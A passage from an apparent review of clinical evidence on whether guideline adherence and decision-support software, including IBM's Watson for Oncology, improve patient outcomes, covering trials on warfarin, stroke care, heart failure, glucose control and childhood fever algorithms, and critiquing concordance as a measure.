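The most ambitious of these projects, on atrial fibrillation, has produced two different answers. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. From 2006, American guidelines based the decision to prescribe warfarin on the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke.

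Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system. They took the first mention of the score in a doctor's notes as a sign that the doctor had begun to use it. Afterward, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk patients. Even doctors who knew about the score departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

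To judge these departures, the researchers used machine learning on individual patients' data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin helps different kinds of patient. Comparing treated and untreated veterans would have brought the confounding back. They estimated that warfarin lowers the risk of stroke by about 3 percentage points for veterans near the bottom of the range of benefit and 6 points for those near the top.

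Doctors chose patients for warfarin about as well as a random rule would have. If they had treated the same number of people but picked those with the highest CHADS2 scores, they would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed they caused. A better score, based on all the trial evidence about who benefits, would have raised the gain to 22%. Making every doctor aware of CHADS2, without stricter adherence, would have produced a gain of only 1%.

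These figures favour the guideline, but they show little about which patients bleed. The trials gave no conclusive evidence that warfarin causes more bleeding in some patients than in others. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, found that the veterans with the most to gain from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding. The veterans' average bleeding risk without treatment was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% for the people in the trials. The guideline's value therefore depends on whether warfarin adds about the same amount of bleeding for everyone or adds more for people already prone to bleed.

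Two invented patients show why this matters.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in stroke risk on warfarin | 6 points | 3 points |
| Bleeding risk without warfarin | 8% | 2% |
| **If warfarin adds 2.5 points of bleeding for everyone** | | |
| Strokes prevented per bleed caused | 6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4 | 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 |
| **If warfarin adds half of the patient's existing risk** | | |
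| Strokes prevented per bleed caused | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

A guideline that ranks patients by stroke risk will usually put the first patient ahead, which is correct under the first assumption but not the second.

Abaluck and colleagues applied both assumptions to the veterans' data. If the extra bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, none of the doctors they simulated did better than the CHADS2 score. If it is proportional to existing risk, more than 90% did, and strict adherence could be worse than choosing patients at random. We can't tell from the trials which assumption is right. Among trial patients, bleeding on warfarin rose with predicted risk, which points towards the second assumption, but the same predictions failed for patients who weren't taking the drug.

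Chan, a member of the team, attributes the problem to guidelines that cover one disease at a time and ignore interactions that can make a treatment harmful. Doctors' own judgement is not a safe alternative, because *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty* finds faults both in clinical judgement and in some of the research methods behind evidence-based medicine. The balance between preventing strokes and causing bleeding has also shifted since the study period ended in 2013. Newer blood thinners prevent strokes about as well as warfarin and may cause less bleeding, which would make a guideline that ignores bleeding less dangerous to follow.

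A developer can use studies like these to find where practice departs from guidelines and which departures are associated with worse outcomes, but not to estimate how many lives an AI adviser would save by raising a hospital's concordance from 57% to 90%. To estimate that, investigators would have to give the advice to some doctors or patients at random and compare patients' outcomes with and without it.

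## Randomised trials of software that steers clinicians towards a protocol

More than a hundred randomised trials have tested clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient. A typical system checks patients' records and reminds the doctor when someone with diabetes is overdue for a kidney test. The system's rules usually come from guidelines, so a trial of it comes close to testing guideline agreement itself.

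*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan et al., 2020) pooled 108 studies, most of them randomised, with about 1.2 million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints, the share of patients who reached a guideline's target, such as a blood-pressure goal, rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. Most such targets are surrogate endpoints, so this gain doesn't show that patients lived longer or had fewer strokes.

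*Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, an earlier review of 55 trials in long-term illness, found a similar gap between process and outcomes. Of the 48 trials that measured the process of care, 25 found an improvement, compared with 11 of the 36 that measured patient outcomes, which were again mostly surrogates.

These results don't prove that the extra care was useless. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 10% to 8%, and half of the eligible patients already take it. Software that raises that share by 5.8 percentage points would prevent about one stroke for every 860 eligible patients (0.058 × 0.02 = 0.00116). A trial would need nearly a million patients in each group to detect that difference with 80% power. Ordinary decision support changes care too little for most trials to show whether the change helped.

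### Stroke care in 77 Chinese hospitals

GOLDEN BRIDGE II is one of the few trials of AI decision support large enough to look for an effect on patients. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that analyses brain scans, suggests what caused a stroke and recommends treatment from guidelines. The investigators randomly assigned whole hospitals to use the system or carry on as usual. They enrolled patients who, within the previous seven days, had had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery).

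Their main outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. They also measured concordance, with a score that covered 13 steps, eight at the start of the hospital stay and five at discharge (NeuroNews, *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*). Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026) report the results in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*.

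| | Hospitals with the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 38 | 39 |
| Patients | 11,054 | 10,549 |
| Recommended steps carried out | 77,049 of 84,276 (91.4%) | 70,794 of 78,834 (89.8%) |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 (4.0%) | 576 (5.5%) |

After adjustment, the risk of a new event within three months was 26% lower with the software (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93), and bleeding was no more common. This is the best evidence so far that guideline-based AI can help patients.

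It is less clear that better concordance produced the benefit. The software raised the score by only 1.6 points. Each patient was eligible for between seven and eight of the steps, so the gain amounts to about one extra step for every eight patients. The trial found one fewer vascular event for every 95 patients. If the extra steps were the whole explanation, every 12 or so prevented one event within three months, and hardly any step in stroke prevention works that well.

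The system may have helped in ways the score didn't capture. For example, a doctor who learns that a clot probably came from the heart will choose a different drug from one who thinks it came from a narrowed artery in the neck, and both prescriptions could get the maximum score. Staff in the intervention hospitals also had training and knew they were in a trial. Chance differences between hospitals could explain some of the gap, though the result held when Zhang and colleagues analysed it hospital by hospital.

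Patients in the software group were not measurably less disabled. At three months, 11.8% of them needed help in daily life or had died, compared with 9.6% under usual care, according to figures NeurologyLive reported from a 2024 conference. That difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.97 to 1.59). An emergency doctor who reviewed the paper found it slightly odd that vascular events fell but disability didn't.

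According to NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), the investigators told a conference that 3.0% of patients in the software group had died within a year, compared with 3.5% in the other group, and called the difference significant. But in the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths at any point. This is probably because the final analysis allowed more fully for similarities between patients in the same hospital, which makes small differences less certain. The funders included a technology company, Beijing Ande Yizhi, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*.

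### Heart failure drugs at full dose

The STRONG-HF trial involved no AI, but it tested a far larger change in care. Doctors had known for years that several kinds of drug help people with heart failure, and that many patients leave hospital on low doses or without some of them. *Changes in Liver Function Tests, Congestion, and Prognosis After Acute Heart Failure*, a later analysis, describes the trial's design. Investigators enrolled 1,078 patients who were about to go home after acute heart failure and whose doses were still too low. They randomly assigned half to usual care. The other half started or increased three kinds of drug before discharge and came back for examinations and blood tests after one, two, three and six weeks.

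*High-intensity care for GDMT titration* reports the results of care that aimed to reach full doses of guideline-directed medical therapy (GDMT) two weeks after discharge. By day 90, 49% of the intensive group were taking the full dose of a beta-blocker, compared with 4% under usual care. The figures were 55% and 2% for a second class of drug, and 84% and 46% for a third. Within 180 days, 15.2% of the intensive group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% under usual care (risk ratio 0.66, interval 0.50 to 0.86).

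The monitoring board stopped the trial early because the benefit seemed clear. Early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect, since a board is most likely to stop a trial when the results look unusually good. Most of the difference was in readmissions rather than deaths, and the doctors who decided whether to readmit a patient knew which group the patient was in. The extra visits themselves may also have helped, because weekly examinations let a doctor catch problems before they become emergencies. An AI that recommended the same doses without the visits might achieve less, and might do harm if nobody checked the patient's kidneys and blood pressure.

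Even so, clinicians in the trial did not always raise the dose to the target. About half of the intensive group never reached the full dose of a beta-blocker, and patients with low blood pressure or more severe symptoms were the least likely to reach it. The strategy worked with clinicians holding back when they saw a reason to.

### Tight glucose control

People in intensive care often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001, investigators in Leuven, Belgium, reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit. They used insulin to keep some patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, about the level of a healthy person before breakfast. The usual practice was to let it rise to around 180 or 200. The tighter control cut deaths by nearly half.

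The same team then tried tight glucose control on 1,200 patients in the hospital's medical unit. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, complications fell but deaths did not. VISEP, a German trial in patients with severe sepsis, stopped early because tight control caused too many episodes of hypoglycaemia, blood sugar low enough to injure the brain or kill.

The American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists in 2007 and the American Diabetes Association in 2008 nevertheless advised tight glucose control for critically ill patients in general, both citing grade A evidence. *Quantity Over Quality*, an article on hospital quality measures, reports that an American surgical care programme made glucose control one of these measures, and that intensive care units for non-surgical patients began to use it too.

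Hospitals found the target hard to reach. A nurse had to measure glucose every hour or two and work out a new insulin dose each time, and a mistake could cause hypoglycaemia. *Towards a feasible algorithm for tight glycaemic control in critically ill patients* reviewed the protocols that units had tried, and compared them by how many readings fell in the desired range, the average glucose and how often patients had hypoglycaemia. Shulman, Finney and colleagues (2007), in *Tight glycaemic control*, studied how closely staff in a 22-bed unit could keep to the Leuven range when a computer calculated the dose. Researchers were by now working on how to deliver the treatment better, although the evidence for its benefit came from a single hospital.

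NICE-SUGAR, published in 2009, tested whether tight glucose control helped patients in a trial of 6,104 people at 42 hospitals. Staff looked up insulin doses from algorithms on a website, which aimed for a glucose of 81 to 108 mg/dL in the tight-control group and 180 or less in the other. Glucose averaged 115 in the tight-control group, slightly above the target range, and 144 in the other. As in CAST, the treatment improved the surrogate but more patients died. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the other group, or about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other.

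Later reviews differ on how harmful tight control is. *Quantity Over Quality* cites a 2011 meta-analysis that found no clear effect on deaths, while *Strict glycemic control to prevent surgical site infections in gastroenterological surgery* reports several meta-analyses confirming the harm. Neither view supports the original advice, and in 2011 the American College of Physicians recommended against intensive insulin therapy for critically ill patients.

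*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that intensive care doctors in those countries hadn't adopted tight glucose control before 2009, despite the recommendations, and that their patients' glucose was already in the range that NICE-SUGAR used for its comparison group. An audit of guideline agreement in 2008 would have scored their units badly for giving the treatment that turned out to be safer.

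Software developers, meanwhile, kept getting better at keeping patients' glucose within a target range. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* compared a program called LOGIC-Insulin with trained nurses in 1,550 patients. The trial used a penalty index that rises as glucose strays above or below the target range. The median penalty was 10.8 with the program and 17.1 with nurses. But both groups had the same glucose target, so the trial couldn't show whether the target was worth reaching.

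In the TGC-Fast trial (2023), Belgian investigators, including the Leuven group, used LOGIC-Insulin to hold glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL in half of 9,230 intensive care patients, and gave the other half insulin only above 215. The software did almost exactly what its makers intended. The typical morning reading was 107 in the tight group and 140 in the other, and severe hypoglycaemia was rare in both (1.0% and 0.7%). Within 90 days, 10.5% of patients had died with tight control and 10.1% without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The two groups also left intensive care equally soon.

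Together, the two trials suggest that safer dosing can remove much of the harm from tight control without producing any benefit. They aren't perfectly comparable. The TGC-Fast patients were less ill and received no intravenous feeding in their first week, whereas patients in the first Leuven trial received a lot of it. Intravenous feeding raises blood sugar, so tight control may have helped in 2001 mainly by counteracting the feeding. If so, the original finding depended on how one hospital fed its patients, and the guidelines had turned it into advice for everyone.

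### The evidence behind the rule

To a developer in 2008, the advice to give full doses of heart failure drugs would have looked much like the advice to control glucose tightly. Major professional bodies supported both and graded the evidence highly, and hospitals were falling short on both. Getting clinicians to follow the advice more closely helped patients in the case of heart failure drugs but not in the case of glucose control.

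The two differed in the trials behind them. Several large multicentre trials had shown that beta-blockers and other heart failure drugs prevent deaths. For tight glucose control, the evidence on deaths came from one surgical unit, and the same team had failed to repeat the result on another ward of the same hospital. The level of evidence is therefore too coarse to decide what to build into software. A developer also has to check whether investigators at other hospitals found the same thing, whether they counted deaths or only measured a laboratory value, and whether their patients were like those the software will be used for. The published papers already contained this information before NICE-SUGAR reported.

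This pattern was seen with hindsight and won't always predict the result. Even good trials can go partly out of date, as those of beta-blockers after a heart attack did.

### Two algorithms for children with fever

Most trials of decision support compare it with usual care, so they test the software and its rules together. In *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests*, Keitel, Kagoro and colleagues (2017) gave clinicians in both groups of a Tanzanian trial an Android app, but varied the app's recommendations between the groups. Of all these trials, this one comes closest to directly comparing a guideline with newer evidence.

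The guideline was the World Health Organization's Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (IMCI), which health workers in poorer countries use to decide which sick children need antibiotics or a hospital. It relies on symptoms and signs such as fast breathing. Keitel and colleagues write that its makers chose those signs from expert opinion and small studies about 30 years earlier, when bacteria and parasites caused more of the fevers and viruses caused fewer. One app, ALMANACH, was a revised electronic version of IMCI. The other, ePOCT, kept IMCI's basic structure, but its developers did a new review of the research and added measurements of blood oxygen, haemoglobin and, for some children, two blood proteins that rise in bacterial infection.

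ALMANACH diagnoses pneumonia in a child who has a cough and takes 50 or more breaths a minute, and recommends an antibiotic. If a child has a cough and breathes fast for their age and temperature, ePOCT calls for a C-reactive protein test and recommends an antibiotic only if the result is 80 milligrams per litre or more. ALMANACH classified 330 children as having non-severe pneumonia, while ePOCT found only 10 with a bacterial infection of the lower airways.

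The trial enrolled children aged 2 to 59 months at nine clinics in Dar es Salaam. Clinicians switched apps every two weeks so that differences in their skill wouldn't bias the comparison. "Clinical failure" meant severe symptoms at any time in the first week, pneumonia on or after day 3, or symptoms that persisted at day 7.

| | ePOCT | ALMANACH |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,586 | 1,583 |
| Antibiotic at the first visit | 182 (11.5%) | 470 (29.7%) |
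| Referred to hospital at the first visit | 104 (6.6%) | 46 (2.9%) |
| Clinical failure by day 7 | 37 (2.3%) | 65 (4.1%) |
| Later admission to hospital, or death, by day 30 | 10 (0.6%) | 24 (1.5%) |

Across both groups, clinicians departed from their app's advice only once, so the groups differed in the advice itself. A grader that used IMCI as its answer key would have marked ePOCT down for withholding antibiotics from coughing children, although children treated with ePOCT's guidance did better.

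The size of ePOCT's advantage over ALMANACH is uncertain. Keitel and colleagues had planned only to show that ePOCT was not worse by more than 3 percentage points, which it clearly wasn't. They added the test for superiority afterwards (risk ratio 0.57, interval 0.38 to 0.85). Nearly half of the difference came from counting a cough with fast breathing on day 3 as treatment failure, though they concede it may be the normal course of a viral infection. The difference in severe symptoms, such as convulsions or low oxygen, is harder to dismiss, since these developed in 8 children with ePOCT and 22 with ALMANACH.

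The trial can't separate the effect of ePOCT's rules from the effect of its equipment. ePOCT found 20 children with severe anaemia by measuring haemoglobin, while ALMANACH classified five as severely anaemic by the paleness of their palms, and only one of those five had a low haemoglobin reading. ePOCT also identified 55 children with severe malnutrition by weight and arm measurements, while ALMANACH identified one. A clinic without the equipment couldn't follow ePOCT's advice, however good the evidence for it.

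Software that holds clinicians to an imperfect guideline, such as the older one, can still greatly improve care where usual practice is poor. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* describes an earlier Tanzanian study that compared ALMANACH with ordinary care. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 15.4% of children with the app and 84.3% without it. After a week, 97.3% of the children in the app group were cured, compared with 92.0% of those who received ordinary care.

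### ePOCT+ in ordinary clinics

The developers then extended the algorithm, now called ePOCT+, to children from birth to age 14 and tested it under everyday conditions. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% under usual care. Clinical failure rates were 3.7% with ePOCT+ and 3.8% under usual care, and nine and 11 children died, respectively.

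The software cut antibiotic use by two-thirds without measurable harm to the children, but it didn't reproduce the better recovery of the 2017 trial. Clinicians didn't use the app for nearly a quarter of the children in the ePOCT+ facilities, and parents reported the outcome instead of trained staff examining the child. The ePOCT+ facilities also received mentoring and feedback on their prescribing, which may explain part of the fall in antibiotic use.

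*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ePOCT+ in 32 health centres in Rwanda. The researchers allocated the centres by geography, not at random. Half used the software from the start, and the rest joined after five months. Among consultations that clinicians completed in the app, antibiotic prescribing fell from 70.5% to 24.5%. If every unfinished case ended in an antibiotic, the fall was from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the researchers think the true effect is closer to this second estimate.

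A lower rate of antibiotic prescribing is a process measure, and it can mislead, as the four-hour rule for pneumonia did. Software that never recommended an antibiotic would score best on it. *Better, not just fewer* (Sulis and MacFadden, 2026) argues for improving prescriptions as well as reducing them, so the outcomes in Rwanda are important. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with ePOCT+.

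| Outcome within a week | ePOCT+ centres against control centres | Control centres after against before adopting ePOCT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical failure | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.10) |
| In hospital on the first or second day | 2.02 (1.21 to 3.38) | 1.29 (0.83 to 1.99) |
| In hospital later | 1.93 (1.17 to 3.16) | 1.66 (0.97 to 2.82) |
| Death, or a later hospital stay without a referral | 1.88 (1.11 to 3.15) | 1.64 (0.94 to 2.85) |

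Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that the centres that started first had sicker children, since the differences were not significant in the before-and-after comparison. That may be right, but the estimates in that comparison are in the same direction, and two of the intervals barely include 1. Good software should also lead to some extra admissions. ePOCT+ detected far more severe illness, and a child with severe anaemia belongs in hospital. Later admissions without a referral are more worrying, because they could include children whom the clinic should have treated or referred immediately.

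The randomised trial in Tanzania provides better evidence on this point, and it found little difference in such admissions (57 children and 50, adjusted risk ratio 1.14, interval 0.77 to 1.69). In Rwanda these outcomes were rare (0.66% and 0.36% of children for the last row of the table), and about 30% of families couldn't be reached for follow-up. A large harm is unlikely, though a modest one remains possible.

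Rwandan clinicians also rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses the software proposed, and it had not recommended about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed. Kulinkina and colleagues think this happened because clinicians still relied on their own judgement, and expect closer supervision to reduce it. But some clinicians may have noticed something about a child that the software gave them no way to record.

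## Watson for Oncology, a system built to agree with experts

Most of the software in those trials followed written rules. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which went into commercial use in 2015, learned its treatment advice from a few cancer specialists at one American hospital. IBM promoted it by reporting its "concordance" with doctors elsewhere, a measure of agreement with expert consensus rather than with a guideline. By 2018, 230 hospitals were using it.

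### How specialists trained the system

Watson for Oncology's advice came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who taught it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, rather than from its own analysis of the library it searched. The software used that library to find evidence to attach to each option. According to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*, it had taken in nearly 15 million pages by the end of 2015, including more than 200 textbooks.

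STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes the training in more detail, based on two internal IBM presentations from 2017. One or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using made-up patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had taken statistical advice on how many were enough.

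Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that the developers had started with real past patients, but that IBM then decided invented ones were more suitable. The cancer center argued that old records reflect earlier standards of care and cover only the treatments those patients received. Although these are real drawbacks, invented patients have no outcomes, so the system could learn which treatment a specialist would choose but not how patients fared on it.

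Hospital staff entered each patient's details by hand. The breast cancer module listed 270 attributes, such as other illnesses and earlier treatments (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*). The software then sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", with links to guidelines and research. IBM kept the scoring method confidential, according to *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019). Doctors could therefore read the evidence but not see how much weight the software gave it.

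### What counted as agreement

The best-known evaluation took place at a Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared the software's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board. They reported 93% concordance, counting a case as concordant if the board's treatment appeared in either the software's "recommended" or "for consideration" group.

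Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, traced how that figure was reached. At the first comparison, concordance was 73%, and the board's treatment matched a "recommended" option in only 46% of cases. Because some of the board's decisions were up to two years old, the researchers asked it to reconsider the cases where it had disagreed with the software, and its revised decisions raised concordance to 93%. They didn't ask it to reconsider the cases where it had agreed, so concordance could only rise. If the board had also reviewed those cases and moved away from the software's options in a tenth of them, final concordance would have been about 86%.

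Andrew Norden, an IBM executive and co-author, said the study wasn't designed to show whether the software or the doctors were right, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, but he thought the agreement showed the system was useful. One of the internal presentations Norden gave in 2017 described IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

Scores at other hospitals varied widely. The table adds the Korean study by Kim, Woo and colleagues, from Incheon, and three studies from China: *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, from Shanghai; *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from Wenzhou; and *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020),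 from Qingdao.

| Hospital and cancer | Patients | Matched "recommended" | Matched "recommended" or "for consideration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, breast, first comparison | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Bengaluru, breast, after the second review | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| Incheon, colorectal | 69 | 46% | 87% |
| Shanghai, colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| Wenzhou, colorectal | 175 | 44% | 67% |
| Qingdao, stomach | 235 | 43% | 54% |

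The scores also leave out patients the software couldn't handle. Tian and colleagues excluded 63 such patients, and counting them as disagreements would lower the Qingdao score from 54% to 43%.

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies. Seven of them, with 1,738 patients, had complete data. Watson labeled the doctors' treatment "recommended" for 55% of these patients, "for consideration" for 29% and "not recommended" for 10%, and didn't offer it for the other 6%. Concordance was 55% if only "recommended" counts as agreement, and 84% if "for consideration" counts too.

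### What the scores mixed together

Many disagreements involved no mistake. In Qingdao, 55 patients with stomach cancer received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a combination that Chinese doctors had adopted partly from Japanese guidelines. The software, which relied on American practice, didn't offer it. If it had, concordance would have risen from 54% to 78% without any change in patients' care. Zhou and colleagues cite a Chinese lung cancer study in which adding two local drugs would have raised concordance from 66% to 93%.

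In Incheon, both the software and the doctors recommended regorafenib for some patients with advanced rectal cancer, but some of them received an older drug because the national insurer didn't cover regorafenib.

In other cases the software was probably wrong. A Korean breast cancer study found only 23.2% agreement, the lowest for that cancer among the 26 Watson studies that Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018) report in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment* that the software couldn't identify patients who could safely skip chemotherapy, because it didn't have results from the gene test doctors use to make that decision. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer and active tuberculosis for whom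 the software advised standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first, because the standard plan could have made it spread rapidly.

The software could also fall behind clinical practice. After South Korea's insurer began paying for biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, doctors adopted them, but the software kept ranking older chemotherapy first. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on metastatic disease fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

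The doctors may sometimes have been at fault. Mao and colleagues identified 13 patients who received what they call excessive chemotherapy, including six for whom the software had advised only monitoring. In a concordance study, these cases count against the software, as does the tuberculosis case.

The doctors and the software often preferred different treatments, though both usually followed the same guideline. In Incheon, the doctors' choices matched the main American cancer guideline in 97% of cases and the software's matched it in 88%, but the doctors chose a treatment the software "recommended" in only 46%. The guideline often lists several acceptable treatments, and the doctors and the software ranked them differently. Even at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the software agreed with the hospital's own oncologists 90% of the time in one study and 50% in another, according to OncLive's *IBM's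 Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*.

### A blinded comparison in Thailand

Suwanvecho and colleagues used a better method at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They paired the software's top treatment with the one the patient had received, and found the two identical in 166 of 313 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists then judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from the software.

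| Panel's judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the hospital's acceptable | 47 |
| Only the software's acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

An ordinary concordance study would have counted all 147 cases as failures by the software. The panel found that the software had offered an acceptable treatment in 72 of them, including 19 where the hospital had not. The hospital's doctors still did better, with acceptable treatments in 100 cases.

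This comparison probably favoured the hospital, because the panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices. A treatment that was better than local practice could be judged unacceptable. Practice had also changed between the patients' treatment and the panel's review, which may explain some of the 28 pairs in which neither treatment was acceptable. IBM funded the study.

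### Unsafe recommendations and IBM's reply

IBM's specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to the presentations that STAT saw. In one example, the software recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal haemorrhage and carries a boxed warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

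Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this case was part of system testing and didn't involve a real patient. STAT found no mention in the documents of harm to patients. IBM said it had improved the product in response to feedback and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the previous year, and had added national guidelines for several cancers.

One such dangerous recommendation among the 638 cases in Bengaluru would lower the concordance score by less than 0.2 percentage points.

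The drug's label would have been a better check in this case than the preferences of one or two specialists. Norden's presentation suggested basing the advice on standard guidelines and marking Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches separately. Doctors could then have seen where the hospital departed from the guidelines and asked why.

### Survival without a trial

The three Chinese studies in the table measured survival as well as agreement. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched the software's options survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, their risk of death was still 63% lower (hazard ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.63). Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wenzhou, and Wu and colleagues reported better survival in the matching group in Shanghai.

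Tian and colleagues took this as support for the software, but the difference in treatment is unlikely to explain a gap that large. About half of the patients in the non-matching group received S-1 plus oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective. Confounding by indication is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Doctors may depart from standard treatment when a patient is frail, and some patients can't afford it. The analysis did not adjust for general fitness or ability to pay.

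A randomised trial could have dealt with this problem, but all 26 Watson studies in Wu's review were retrospective or observational. Norden warned in a presentation that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best", since IBM was already selling the system around the world. IBM left the business without publishing a trial of patient outcomes. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, the division behind the system, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

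### Whether concordance is evidence

In *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) argue that concordance, or agreement between the software and doctors, is weak evidence of whether advice is good. Both may have found the best treatment, or both may have missed it, leaving the doctors with false confidence. When they disagree, either may be right. At the main hospital in Copenhagen, about a third of the software's plans for 31 virtual patients were completely different from what the doctors would have done. The doctors blamed American studies that they considered biased, but the concordance score couldn't show whether they were right to discount those studies.

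Suppose each of 100 patients has exactly one best treatment, and a tumour board chooses it for 80 of them.

| System | Patients given the best treatment | Agreement with the board |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the board, but gets 10 of its correct cases wrong | 70 | 90% |
| Copies the board, but corrects 10 of its mistakes | 90 | 90% |
| Always finds the best treatment | 100 | 80% |

A developer who used concordance to choose among these systems couldn't tell the first two apart and would reject the perfect one. The same problem affects AI graders that researchers validate by their agreement with clinicians.

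Concordance still has some value. In this example, a system that agrees with the board 90% of the time can be at most 10 patients better or worse than the board. If separate evidence shows that the board's patients do well, a close copy could help a hospital with no cancer specialists. But this reasoning holds only if agreement means that the system and the board name the same single treatment. The 93% figure from Bengaluru doesn't meet that condition, because a treatment counted as a match if it appeared anywhere in two groups of options.

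Tupasela and Di Nucci recommend population studies and long-term cohorts as better evidence. These would at least measure what happened to patients, but the Qingdao results show that such comparisons can easily mislead.

### Testing the disagreements

Concordance can also rise because doctors start to follow the software. In an American study, *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, oncologists chose treatments for breast cancer with and without the software's advice. According to Wu and colleagues, seeing the advice raised agreement among oncologists new to breast cancer from 62.5% to 87.9%, while agreement among experts stayed at 80.8%. The less experienced doctors may have made better choices, or they may have deferred to the software.

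A trial that gave the software to the doctors of half its patients would have needed to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which the software changed 5% of decisions about high-risk breast cancer. Even if those changes cut the affected patients' risk of death from 30% to 20%, the overall death rate would fall by only half a percentage point. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 130,000 patients in each group.

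IBM could have learned more by studying only the cases where the software and the tumour board disagreed. For each new patient, the two would choose a treatment separately. Where they differed, specialists from other hospitals would judge both options against the trial evidence, without knowing their source. If both were acceptable and available, and the patient consented, investigators would assign one at random and compare survival and side effects.

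To detect the same fall in deaths, from 30% to 20%, this trial would need about 300 patients in each group, or about 1,250 in each if deaths fell only to 25%. In Bangkok, 17% of the pairs contained two different but acceptable treatments. At that rate, investigators could find 600 patients among about 3,500 cases, or roughly 15 cases from each of the 230 hospitals that used the system. Longer survival on the software's choices would have shown that it could improve on the board's. If the software had only come to agree with the board more often, its concordance score would have risen without its patients living any longer.

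## Language-model advisers in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

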